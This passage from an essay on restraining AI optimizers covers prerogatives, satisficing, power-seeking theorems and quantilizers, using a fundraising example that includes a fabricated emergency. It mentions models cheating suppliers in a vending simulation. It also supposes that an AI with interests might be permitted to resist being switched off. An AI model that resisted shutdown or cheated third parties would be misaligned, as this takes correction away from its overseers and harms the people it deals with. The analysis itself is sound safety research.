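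But an AI often acts for someone who does have interests. The philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward has argued that people can sometimes pass on such permissions to a proxy. Suppose a drowning man may save himself instead of two strangers. If he can pass that permission on, his proxy may save him too, although a neutral bystander would have to save the two. Similarly, an AI that plans Nadia's work could schedule the ordinary appeal and leave her weekend free. In the formula, C would then be the cost to Nadia. An AI that manages her savings could keep some money for her retirement without having to weigh each dollar against the needs of strangers.

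A proxy has no more permission than the person it acts for. If the AI can write the well-researched appeal by itself overnight, Nadia gives up nothing to get the better appeal, so she has no permission to pass on. The AI also can't hold back in her name if she wants to give up her weekend for the charity. Kagan's problem also arises, because the multiplier alone would let the AI harm strangers for Nadia's benefit. The models that cheated their suppliers in Andon Labs' simulated vending business were making money for an owner, but an owner's prerogative shouldn't cover cheating. So an AI proxy needs the ban on harming others that Scheffler explored, at least as much as a person does.

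An AI with interests and lasting projects of its own might have a claim to some prerogative. Scheffler's concern for integrity was about how an agent's values and actions fit together in a unified personality, and it isn't obvious that only humans could have one. But such a prerogative would be unwelcome to designers who want a restrained AI. With an M of 5, an AI that lost something by being switched off would be permitted to resist as long as other people lost no more than five times as much.

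### Guarding against a wrong objective

The designers' reason for restraint applies even if the AI has nothing to lose. The fundraising AI in the earlier example measures funds but not harm, and its designers can't tell which actions do harm. Suppose they have good reason to think that a careful human fundraiser does at most 1.1 units of harm on average. If the AI takes each action at most k times as often as she does, its expected harm can't exceed k × 1.1. It would reach that limit if all the harm came from the action whose frequency the AI had raised the most.

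The table applies this to three ways of acting. The guaranteed result is the expected funds minus the worst possible harm.

| Way of acting | Expected funds | Largest increase over the human's rate (k) | Worst possible harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the human | 5.10 | 1 | 1.10 | 4.00 |
| Copy her but skip the laziest option | 6.43 | 1.43 | 1.57 | 4.86 |
| Always take the top-scoring action | 12 | 1000 | 1100 | −1088 |

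An AI that wants the best guarantee will copy the human but skip her laziest option. In symbols, it chooses the way of acting π that makes

min EV_h(π)

as large as possible. Here h is a possible pattern of hidden harm, EV_h(π) is the expected net result of acting in that way if h is the true pattern, and "min" means the lowest such result among all the patterns the designers can't rule out. Decision theorists call this rule maximin.

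This AI is a maximizer, not a satisficer, even though it accepts 6.43 in funds when it could score 12. It ranks its options by their guaranteed result and never checks whether a result is good enough. How much it holds back depends on how much harm the designers can't rule out. If the human's habits could do no more than 0.001 units of harm on average, always taking the top-scoring action would guarantee 12 − 1000 × 0.001 = 11, and the AI should do that instead of either of the other two.

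Designers could also include the possible error in an ordinary expected value calculation. If they think a fabricated emergency has a probability p of doing 1000 units of harm, and otherwise does none, its expected value is 12 − 1000p. Once p is above 0.3%, this is less than the pushy phone campaign's score of 9. But the designers first have to think of the harm and estimate its probability, much as Simon's seller needs to know the odds of future offers. The guaranteed result requires only a limit on the average harm from a trusted person's habits. This is a weaker requirement, but still a demanding one, since the worst harm may come from something she does one time in a thousand.

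Scheffler's formula lets Nadia send either the ordinary or the well-researched appeal, so she isn't maximizing by another standard. If she maximized a total that counted her own costs five times, doing nearly nothing would score 2, the ordinary appeal would score 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the well-researched appeal would score 8 − 7.5 = 0.5. She would then have to send the ordinary appeal. The formula gives her a choice, whereas the possibility of error gives the designers a reason to prefer a particular way of acting.

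### Where the two reasons part

Four changes to the fundraising case separate the reason based on the agent's interests from the reason based on the agent's possible error. The table shows the effect of making each change alone.

| Change | Reason based on the agent's interests | Reason based on possible error |
|---|---|---|
| The objective becomes certain | Stays | Disappears |
| The best act costs the agent nothing | Disappears | Stays |
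| The loss from stopping short falls on others | Permits a limited loss | Counts the loss in full |
| The principal asks for the best | Usually disappears | Mostly stays |

Certainty about the objective makes no difference to Nadia, who already knew what each appeal was worth. She is permitted to do less than the best because of the weekend she would lose. If the AI were certain of the objective, it would have no reason to imitate the careful human, since it could maximize the true net result.

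If the best act requires no sacrifice from the agent, the agent's own interests no longer justify doing less, but the possibility of error still can. Suppose a volunteer does all the research for the better appeal, so that Nadia can send it as easily as the ordinary one. She now has to send it. The AI's reason for restraint is unchanged, because it never depended on the AI's own burdens. Its designers may even have more reason to worry, because an AI might lack the reluctance that could stop a human fundraiser from faking an emergency.

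When the loss from stopping short falls on other people, Nadia may cause it only up to a limit. Suppose the well-researched appeal would do 12 units of good instead of 8. Others would then lose 7 if she chose the ordinary one, which is more than 5 × 1, so she would have to do the research. An AI that acts on the possibility of error has no such allowance. If it copied the human, it would guarantee 4.00 instead of 4.86, and the people the charity helps would bear the difference. Doubt about the objective can't justify that loss, because the calculation has already allowed for the worst harm. Caution beyond what the doubt supports is therefore waste, even if it looks modest. The AI also has no analogue of Kagan's uncle, since a loss it inflicts on someone counts against it in full.

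In the last change, the principal, the person the agent works for, asks for the best. Scheffler suggests that someone who makes a promise ordinarily gives up the right to favor her own interests over those of the person she made it to. If Nadia has promised the charity her best letter, she can't send the ordinary one just to keep her weekend free, though she might still break the promise if that served the general good. An AI acting as a proxy also loses its permission to hold back if the person it acts for wants the best and accepts the sacrifice involved.

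An AI asked for the best result may still be wrong about what that is. A director who says "raise as much as you can" almost certainly doesn't want the AI to fabricate an emergency. The AI does learn something about what she wants from her request, and she could reduce the doubt further by saying which methods she would accept. She can accept risks to her own money or reputation, but not risks to the donors whom a fake emergency would cheat, so the AI still has to limit the risk to them.

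The two reasons also differ in whether the agent may set the restraint aside. Nadia may give up her weekend to do more good than anyone could require of her. The AI may not give up its restraint to do more good by its own score, because it would then fabricate the emergency.

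## Why a lower standard does not by itself limit optimization

The simplest way to build a restrained AI would be to ask it for less. Designers who distrust the funds score could tell the fundraising AI to raise a good enough amount instead of the largest possible one. But the AI may still choose a strange or extreme plan, even though it wouldn't need one to raise that amount.

The Arbital article *Mild optimization* gives the example of asking a powerful AI to paint one car pink. Designers want the AI to paint the car and stop, without filling galaxies with pink cars or looking for ways to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. An AI that behaves this way is a mild optimizer.

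Mildness is about how hard the AI searches for a solution, so an AI with a small task isn't necessarily mild, and neither is one that tries to have little effect on everything else. An AI could put enormous effort into driving its side effects down to zero, which could go wrong if the measure of side effects had even a small flaw. For example, if the designers counted the people who noticed a change, an AI told to paint a car might hide the car afterward. Arbital therefore recommends combining a small task, a low impact and mild optimization, so that each can make up for flaws in the others.

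### One pink car

One way to ask for less is to give the AI an objective that doesn't reward excess. Say its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a thousand pink cars score no higher than one. The AI still maximizes expected utility, which here is the probability that at least one car is pink. Painting one car might make that probability 0.999, because the AI's camera could be faulty or the owner could repaint the car. Painting a second car as a backup might raise it to 0.9999, so the AI paints the second car.

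The gain is only 0.0009, but nothing in the objective counts against it. A third car would add a little more, and so would a guard to protect the paint. More generally, according to Arbital, if for every plan there is a better one that uses slightly more energy, the agent will use all the energy it can get.

Simon's agent also scored outcomes as 1 or 0, but it could stop once it found an option that was sure to be satisfactory, such as a forced mate in chess. No plan for painting a car is completely certain to succeed, so an agent that aims for certainty can always do a little more to improve its chances.

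Designers could penalize the AI for the resources it uses. If each extra car took 0.001 off the score, a second car would add less than that, so the AI would stop at one. But it would still be a maximizer, with a slightly better objective, and it would exploit any resource the designers forgot to include. If the penalty covered cars and paint but not people's time, the AI might phone the owner all night to check that the car was still pink.

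Another way is to keep the score and change the rule for choosing a plan. Suppose the AI may carry out any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. Painting one car passes, and the AI no longer has a reason to prefer a backup. According to Arbital, this rule does make mild behavior possible. But a plan to turn all reachable matter into pink cars, with a 0.99999999 chance of success, also passes. A plan in which the AI replaces itself with a maximizer might pass too.

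A satisficing rule accepts any plan that meets a minimum score, so it can't exclude the highest-scoring plan without excluding every plan. Lowering the minimum can make more plans acceptable, but it never rules any out.

Which plan the AI then chooses depends on how it searches. A person asked to paint a car would never consider the plan for the galaxies, and couldn't carry it out. But an AI that could carry it out might find it as easily as any other. Arbital points out that at many steps in a computation, taking the highest-ranked solution is as easy as taking a random high-ranked one. Being allowed to accept a less good plan saves such an AI no effort. The same is true of HedonMed, the imagined care robot that works out every satisfactory act before choosing one.

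The pink car argument assumes that the AI ranks plans by a single number and has no other values. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that advanced systems would have such crude goals. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

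One conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act with real tools and a score to raise. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, newer models cheated their suppliers. But Thorstad's objection still limits what the pink car example shows. An AI with decent values might well paint one car and stop, with or without a threshold. Its values would then be restraining it, and the designers would be relying on them, whether they knew it or not.

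### A threshold for the fundraising AI

The fundraising AI has no such values, since it scores actions only by expected funds. Suppose its designers let it take any kind of action with a funds score of at least 7. The well-researched appeal scores 8, the pushy phone campaign 9 and the fabricated emergency 12, so the rule permits all three. Nothing in the rule favors the appeal, although it is the only one of the three that does no harm.

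If the AI picks at random, with equal odds, among the three options that meet the threshold, its average net result is (8 + 8 − 988) / 3 = −324. This is better than the maximizer's −988, but copying the careful human would average about 4. She fabricates an emergency one time in a thousand, while the AI would do so one time in three. Raising the threshold to 10 wouldn't help, because only the fabricated emergency would meet it.

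The result also depends on how the AI divides up its options. If it lists ten versions of the fabricated emergency, one for each kind of disaster, it fabricates an emergency ten times out of twelve, and the average falls to −822. If it instead lists 98 versions of the well-researched appeal, one phone campaign and one emergency, it fabricates an emergency only 1% of the time, but the harm is so large that the average is still about −2.

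An AI that follows Simon's stopping rule and takes the first action that meets the threshold might do much better. If it considers actions in the order a careful fundraiser would think of them, it probably reaches the well-researched appeal first, for a net result of 8. If it starts with whatever raises the most money, it chooses the emergency. The threshold is 7 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the search order.

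Designers could also set an upper limit. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, works on AI agents that aim for targets instead of maximizing. *AISC project SatisfIA* gives the example of an AI butler that should make 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C, in at most ten minutes and for at most a dollar, with at least a 95% chance of success. A fundraising AI told to raise between 7 and 10 couldn't run the emergency that raises 12. But it could run a smaller one that raises 8, because the limits apply to how much money the AI raises and not to how it raises it.

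*Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* outlines a procedure that combines a target with separate safety criteria. The agent works out which actions are compatible with its target, uses the criteria to find the candidates that look safest, and picks among these partly at random. One criterion is how much a plan could change the world. The target alone doesn't exclude the smaller emergency, but a criterion like this might.

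### Satisficing and keeping options open

Many AI researchers worry that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to stay switched on, gather resources and keep their options open. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a result of this kind for maximizers in a simple class of models. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the result doesn't depend on maximizing, since it also holds for a satisficer that is equally likely to pick any option above its threshold.

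Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and eventually eat either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent values one of the three outcomes at 10, one at 5 and one at 0. The values can be assigned in six ways, which gives six possible goals. The satisficer in the table picks with equal probability among the outcomes worth at least 3. The last column shows an agent like Simon's, which considers dying first and takes the first outcome worth at least 3.

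| Value of death, cherry, apple | Maximizer's chance of dying | Satisficer's chance of dying | Chance of dying if it considers death first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 10, 0, 5 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 5, 10, 0 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 5, 0, 10 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 0, 10, 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In these theorems, "tend" describes a count over all the ways of reassigning the same values to the outcomes, not what any one agent usually does. The maximizer survives under four of the six goals and dies under two. The satisficer is more likely to survive than to die under two goals, and equally likely to do either under the other four. When Turner and Tadepalli say that both agents tend to survive, they mean that for each agent, at least twice as many goals favor survival as favor death.

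The ratio is two because there are two ways to survive and one way to die. More generally, a set of options contains a copy of a smaller set if swapping some outcomes for others turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. If the larger set contains n such copies, and the swaps leave the whole collection of options unchanged, at least n times as many goals favor the larger set as favor the smaller. The satisficing result assumes a finite number of options.

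The result holds for any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options. Such a rule may maximize or minimize expected utility, draw several options at random and keep the best, or choose each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its expected utility. A quantilizer is also such a rule if its base distribution, the source it draws options from, gives every option the same probability.

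This general result doesn't cover rules that give some options extra weight for another reason. One such rule is a quantilizer that draws on what a careful human would do, since a careful human doesn't take every option equally often. Simon's agent is another example, because its choice depends on the order in which it considers the options. In the table, it dies under four of the six goals. If it had considered death last, it would have survived under all six with the same threshold.

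Staying alive counts as seeking power because a living player can still reach many more outcomes than a dead one. The imbalance can be much larger than two to one. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts in a single room and can reach far more screens by leaving it than by staying. An agent that picks its final screen by expected utility will therefore leave the room under most goals.

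An agent also has to be able to reach these outcomes. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so no reward could make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be easier to redirect from one goal to another, and therefore to show the tendency more strongly. They say that applying their results to real-world agents is speculation, and that they haven't proved that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world.

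In the table, the maximizer and the satisficer that picks evenly both die a third of the time, averaged over the six goals. A player with no goal that chose its outcome at random would die equally often. The satisficer survives more often than not because more of the outcomes involve surviving than dying, not because it has a special drive to stay alive. Its lower standard does not change this.

Thorstad makes a broader objection to the 2021 theorem, and he thinks many of his points also apply to its successors. An agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearranged versions of that goal, so counting those versions is little help in predicting what the agent will do. Thorstad thinks it is hard to assess whether slightly different training would have given the agent one of the other versions. Designers also choose rewards with a purpose in mind, so it isn't clear why training would be as likely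 to produce one version as any other.

Thorstad illustrates the problem with a case he calls Dreamland. In the original model, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Thorstad replaces it with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, which the agent can move among but never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favor entering Dreamland. If agents would really go there, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if a sensible agent would treat moving among these states as no different from being switched off, then the number of states is weak evidence about whether it would avoid shutdown.

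I think this is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. Thorstad also points out that an agent may like to keep its options open without wanting to take control away from everyone else. But the number of options does affect what a satisficer is likely to do if it really picks evenly, as the ten versions of the fabricated emergency show. Designers who rely on a threshold and an even pick need harmless options to greatly outnumber harmful ones in the AI's list, and they may not know whether that is the case.

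### When a modest target does help

A modest target is more useful if the AI improves things by small steps and stops when it reaches the target. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a model in which people care about several features of the world that compete for limited resources, and the AI's objective includes only some of them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. The system's true value is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the AI's score is the sum of those two. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example,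 the true value rose at first, then leveled off and fell quickly. It ended below where it had started, whichever two features they put in the score.

To see why, suppose that revenue and engagement each start at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7. The AI raises the first two equally and takes the resources it needs equally from the other two. The table shows its progress.

| AI's score | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | True value |
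|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 6.40 | 18.81 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 12 | 6 | 3.74 | 19.48 |
| 14 | 7 | 1 | 16 |
| 14.14 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 |

Each extra unit of a feature uses more resources than the last, so at the start, shifting a small amount of resources adds about seven times as much to revenue as it takes from well-being, and everyone gains. Once all four features reach 5, further shifts do more harm than good but still raise the AI's score, so a maximizer continues until diversity and well-being are gone.

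Heitzig has used this model to argue for satisficing, with an example target of 6. In the table, an AI that stopped at 6 would leave a true value of 18.81, while the maximizer would leave 14.14. Any target up to 14 would leave people at least as well off as they were at the start. The net loss comes entirely from the last 0.14 of the score, so even a slightly relaxed target would prevent it.

In this example, the AI gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero, so the damage stops there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where lowering an omitted feature always frees resources for raising the score. If the feature can fall far enough, and any sufficiently large change to the world is impossible or undesirable, an AI that keeps optimizing will eventually push the true value below any given level. This strengthens the case for stopping early.

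But the benefit of stopping early depends on where the AI starts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps raise the true value if the score includes the features that currently do the most good for the resources they use. Suppose the recommender had started with revenue and engagement at 7 and the other two at 1. The true value would again start at 16 but would fall from the first step, so any target above 14 would do harm. Real training can show a similar pattern. In El and Zou's experiment, one model's social media posts became only modestly more popular, but the share containing disinformation nearly tripled.

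The designers also have to choose the target without seeing the last column of the table. The best place to stop is 10, but they would need to measure diversity and well-being to know that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that a person regularly check on the AI and either stop it or give it a new score built from the features that matter most at that point. This requires the AI to change the world slowly enough for the person to keep up, and not to interfere with her corrections.

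The theorem about small steps also assumes that the AI is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted feature only when doing so helps its score. A satisficer need not be efficient. Suppose a capable planner compares finished feed designs instead of adjusting the feed in small steps, and may use any design that scores at least 10. It could choose the design with all four features at 5, which has a true value of 20. It could also choose one with revenue and engagement at 5 and the other two features at 0. Both designs score exactly 10, but the second uses half the resources and has a true value of 10, which is worse than the maximizer's 14.14. An upper limit on the score wouldn't exclude the second design.

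Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an even worse case, in which an AI can destroy a huge amount of some omitted feature for a tiny gain in its score. The only way to guarantee that such an AI does no harm is to switch it off at once. They also show that the problem disappears if the AI leaves every feature outside its score unchanged, since any gain in the score is then a real gain. But this requires building an AI that protects many things that nobody has listed, which they expect to remain difficult.

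## How a quantilizer limits the search

A threshold determines which plans an AI may choose, but not how likely it is to choose a harmful one. An AI that picks with equal probability among the plans that pass ignores how rarely a careful human would fabricate an emergency. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, takes into account how often the human would choose each plan as well as the plan's score.

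A quantilizer needs an objective, a base distribution and a fraction q between 0 and 1, which its designers choose. The base distribution is a trusted source of options and their usual frequencies. The quantilizer ranks the options by the objective and goes down the list from the top, adding up base probabilities until the total reaches q. Then it draws one option at random from this top group, in proportion to the base probabilities. If the base distribution describes what a human would do, a 0.1-quantilizer draws from the best tenth of her behavior, as ranked by the objective, and a 1-quantilizer copies her.

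Let p(a) be the base probability of option a, and Q(a) the chance that the quantilizer picks it. The base probabilities in the top group add up to q, so dividing each by q gives chances that add up to 1:

Q(a) = p(a) / q if a is in the top group, and Q(a) = 0 if it ranks below.

If an option falls on the cutoff line, the quantilizer counts only as much of its probability as is needed to bring the total to q. If several options tie there, they share that amount in proportion to their base probabilities, as in Turner and Tadepalli's definition.

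Suppose the fundraising AI has a q of 0.5. The fabricated emergency ranks first and uses up 0.001 of the 0.5. The phone campaign uses 0.099 and the well-researched appeal 0.2. That leaves 0.2 for the ordinary appeal, which is half of its base probability. After dividing by 0.5, the AI fabricates an emergency 0.2% of the time, runs the phone campaign 19.8% of the time, and sends the well-researched appeal and the ordinary appeal 40% of the time each. It never picks the option of doing nearly nothing. The table repeats the calculation for other values of q.

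| q | Chance of a fabricated emergency | Expected funds | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.103 | 1.099 | 4.004 |
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 6.433 | 1.570 | 4.863 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 7.006 | 2.198 | 4.808 |
| 0.3 | 0.33% | 8.343 | 3.663 | 4.680 |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 8.515 | 5.495 | 3.020 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 9.030 | 10.990 | −1.960 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 12 | 1000 | −988 |

The net result is highest at q = 0.7. As q decreases from there, the net result falls slowly until about 0.3 and then quickly. Lowering q from 0.3 to 0.1 raises only 0.69 more in funds and does 7.3 more harm. But any q from 0.25 up to just below 1 beats copying the human, so the designers could choose a q far from the best value and still gain.

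An even pick becomes riskier when the list has ten versions of the fabricated emergency, but a quantilizer doesn't, because the ten versions still share the 0.1% probability that the human would fabricate an emergency of any kind.

### The cost bound

In the table, expected harm never rises above 1/q times the human's 1.099. This holds in general. Let h(a) be the hidden harm of option a, which can be any number from zero up. Each option's chance under the quantilizer is p(a)/q, or less, or zero, so it is never more than p(a)/q. Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all the options gives

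Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × Σ p(a) × h(a).

The sum on the right is the human's expected harm. So a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The designers don't have to know which options are harmful, because the inequality holds for every pattern of harm, but they need a base distribution whose expected harm is low enough that 10 or 100 times as much is tolerable.

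The actual harm can be well below the bound. In the table, it equals the bound for most values of q because the harmful actions rank at the top. If the human did all her harm by neglect, such as ignoring donors' complaints on the days when she did nearly nothing, a 0.7-quantilizer would do no harm.

Any rule that guarantees at most 1/q times the baseline harm, however harm is spread across the options, must never let the AI take an option more than 1/q times as often as the human does. Suppose an AI ran the phone campaign half the time, about five times as often as the human. If that campaign were the only harmful option, the AI would do about five times as much harm as she does, on average.

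### Why no rule scores higher under the same limit

If the AI can give each option a probability of at most p(a)/q, then at a q of 0.5 the limits are 0.2% for the emergency, 19.8% for the phone campaign, 40% for the well-researched appeal, 80% for the ordinary appeal and 60% for doing nearly nothing. These limits add up to 200%, but the AI has only 100% to assign. To get the highest expected score, it should give the top-scoring option its full limit, then the next, and so on until it has assigned all 100%. The first three options get their full limits and the ordinary appeal gets half of its limit, which are exactly the probabilities the 0.5-quantilizer gives them.

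Any other distribution that obeys the limit on each action's probability leaves some higher-scoring action below its limit while a lower-scoring action has some probability. Shifting some of that probability to the higher-scoring action raises the expected score without breaking the limit. So no rule that obeys the limit has a higher expected score than the quantilizer.

The cautious AI discussed earlier should therefore quantilize when it wants the best guaranteed result. If it ends up risking k times the human's harm, it scores highest as a 1/k-quantilizer. The AI that copied the human but skipped her laziest option was a 0.7-quantilizer.

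The best q depends on k, the largest average harm from the human's habits that the designers can't rule out. A quantilizer guarantees at least its expected funds minus k/q. The AI can start at a q of 1 and keep dropping the lowest-scoring option as long as that option scores less than the current guarantee. Each drop raises the guarantee, just as a class average rises when a below-average pupil leaves. If k is 1.1, as in the earlier example, the AI drops the option of doing nearly nothing but keeps the ordinary appeal, whose score of 5 is above the guarantee of 4.86.

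| Most average harm the designers can't rule out (k) | Best q | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.7 | 4.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 6.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.03 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 11.00 |

If k is above about 3.1, the AI does best to copy the human exactly. If k is above 5.1, the value guaranteed by copying is itself below zero, and the AI should stay switched off if that does no harm. The design therefore depends heavily on k, which the designers can only estimate from the human's record and their own judgment. According to MIRI, Taylor also suggests requiring low impact only within a restricted domain, which might bring more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional rise in harm.

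### When copying or maximizing is better

The cost bound assumes that the objective leaves out only harms. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, considered actions that may also do hidden good. He still assumes that the human's average hidden loss is at most k, but her hidden gains can now offset her hidden losses.

Suppose that nothing the AI does can cause a hidden loss greater than some amount c, while hidden gains have no limit. A maximizer then guarantees its top score minus c, and copying guarantees the human's average score minus k. One of these two gives the best guarantee, because a quantilizer that leaves out any of the human's options has to allow for the full loss c, as the maximizer does, and has a lower score. If no fundraising action could cause a hidden loss of more than 3, the maximizer would guarantee 12 − 3 = 9, far more than copying would. If the possible loss were 1000,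 copying would be much better.

The reason is that the human's good average may depend on an option the quantilizer drops. Suppose that doing nearly nothing has a hidden gain of 1000, perhaps because donors who are left alone give more later, and that the well-researched appeal has a hidden loss of 1500. The human's hidden gains and losses cancel out on average, since 0.3 × 1000 − 0.2 × 1500 = 0. A 0.7-quantilizer never chooses to do nearly nothing, so it misses that gain, and it sends the well-researched appeal more often than she does. Its average hidden loss is (0.2/0.7) × 1500, or about 429.

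If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, these numbers could be arbitrarily large, and only exact copying has any guarantee. Ordinary behavior may meet this condition, because small acts can have large consequences that nobody foresees. MIRI lists this among the known weaknesses of quantilizers, which behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Quantilizing has the best guarantee when hidden effects are only harmful and the harm could be very large. Even then, the score has to improve enough among common options to justify departing from the human's behavior. If every option scored about the same, dropping some would multiply the possible harm for almost no gain. If the human's options did no hidden harm, the AI could take her highest-scoring one.

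Carey thinks that limiting the losses a powerful AI could cause is unrealistic. He expects a fully general, autonomous AI to have large hidden effects, both good and bad, which favors copying a human over quantilizing. Quantilizing might suit a narrower task in which doing somewhat better than a person is enough. The designers would have to convey everything important through either the objective or the human's example, and the AI would have to avoid making large unseen benefits rarer. Whether useful tasks of this kind exist is an open question. Writing a better fundraising letter looks like a plausible candidate, while running a whole charity looks much less plausible.

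### Simon's stopping rule as a quantilizer

An AI can quantilize without a complete list of options. It can draw one option from the base distribution, accept it if its score is at least 7, and otherwise draw again. This is Simon's stopping rule applied to randomly drawn options.

The chance that the AI accepts the well-researched appeal on its first draw is 0.2. With probability 0.7 the first draw scores below 7 and the AI tries again, with the same chances as before. Its total chance of ending with the well-researched appeal is

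0.2 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + …) = 0.2 / 0.3, or about 67%.

The same calculation applies to every option that passes, so the AI chooses each one with its base probability divided by 0.3. The AI is exactly a 0.3-quantilizer, and it needs a little over three draws on average. More generally, if a random draw meets the threshold with probability s, stopping at the first one that does is the same as quantilizing with q = s. For example, if a house seller with no deadline gets random offers, half of them satisfactory, and accepts the first satisfactory one, the seller is a 0.5-quantilizer of offers.

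Simon's rule is equivalent to a quantilizer only if the AI draws actions independently from the base distribution, so the equivalence fails if the AI looks at the most profitable actions first. Slote's permission has no such link to the quantilizer, because it lets Omar choose among the good drafts with whatever odds he likes.

The threshold also determines the bound. At a threshold of 10, which only the fabricated emergency meets, the AI will draw about a thousand times, rejecting honest campaigns until it draws the emergency. This makes it a 0.001-quantilizer, whose expected harm is bounded at 1000 times the human's.

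The designers can prevent this by limiting the number of draws and having the AI do nothing if none meets the threshold. With at most five draws, the chance of drawing a fabricated emergency is 1 − 0.999⁵, or just under 0.5%. For any threshold, an AI limited to R draws takes each option with at most R times its base probability, because it can't take an option it never drew. This limit holds even if nobody knows how often the human meets the threshold.

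*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses limited redrawing to combine several AI models when designers believe that some are safe but don't know which. In each round, the procedure draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes its probability under every model. It accepts the output with a chance equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all of them, where s is the number of models that the designers believe are safe. An output that only one model would produce will therefore probably be rejected. After R rounds without an acceptance, the procedure gives no answer.

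Suppose s is 2 and one of three models writes a certain fake appeal half the time, while the other two each write it one time in a thousand. A round draws that appeal with probability 16.7% but accepts it only about 0.6% of the time when drawn, so each round produces it one time in a thousand. Five rounds produce it at most five times in a thousand, however often the first model writes it. Kalai and colleagues prove that, over R rounds, the chance of an unsafe output is never more than R times the average for the s safest models, whichever outputs are unsafe.

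The proof resembles the quantilizer's cost bound, but consensus sampling has no objective and doesn't look for especially good outputs. It also often fails to answer if the safe models rarely agree, and language models may differ widely even when they are harmless.

### Best-of-n sampling

Developers of language models often use a simpler method, best-of-n sampling. They draw n candidate outputs from a model and keep the one with the highest score, usually according to a second model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. The same kind of bound applies, with n in place of 1/q. An output can be chosen only if it is among the n candidates, and the chance of that is at most n × p(a). So the expected hidden harm is at most n times that of a single draw from the model.

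Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-n produces an output a when no two outputs have the same score. Let F be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than a, and F⁻ the chance that it scores lower. The probability is Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, because all n candidates must score no higher than a but not all of them may score lower. For the phone campaign and n = 2, this is 0.999² − 0.9², or 18.8%.

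The table compares best-of-n with quantilizers that have the same bound.

| Rule | Bound on harm | Expected funds | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5-quantilizer | 2 times | 7.01 | 2.20 | 4.81 |
| Best of 2 | 2 times | 6.46 | 2.19 | 4.27 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 times | 9.03 | 10.99 | −1.96 |
| Best of 10 | 10 times | 8.60 | 10.60 | −2.00 |

In both pairs the quantilizer necessarily raises more. Best-of-2 does nearly nothing in the 9% of cases where both of its draws are lazy, while the 0.5-quantilizer gives that probability to better options. The harm is almost the same, because an action as rare as the fabricated emergency hardly ever comes up twice among the candidates, so best-of-n selects it almost n times as often as the human would.

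The bound on best-of-n gets weaker as developers add candidates. With 100 candidates, the fundraising AI fabricates an emergency 9.5% of the time. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that when the scoring model is imperfect, adding candidates eventually lowers performance. They use a form of rejection sampling to avoid this.

A small change to best-of-n turns it into an approximate quantilizer. The AI draws N candidates, ranks them, and picks one at random from the top k instead of always taking the highest-ranked one. An option a with base probability p(a) appears N × p(a) times on average among the candidates, and each appearance has at most a 1/k chance of being picked, so the option's probability is at most N/k times its base probability. If the fundraising AI draws 100 candidates and picks from the top 50, it fabricates an emergency 0.2% of the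 time instead of 9.5%. Drawing more candidates doesn't raise this risk if the AI still picks from the top half.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) derive this procedure by looking for the rule with the highest expected score after a penalty for giving outputs more than M times their base probability. The best rule draws from the top 1/M of the base distribution, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The approximate version, which uses N candidates, gives any event a probability within 1/N of its probability under the exact version.

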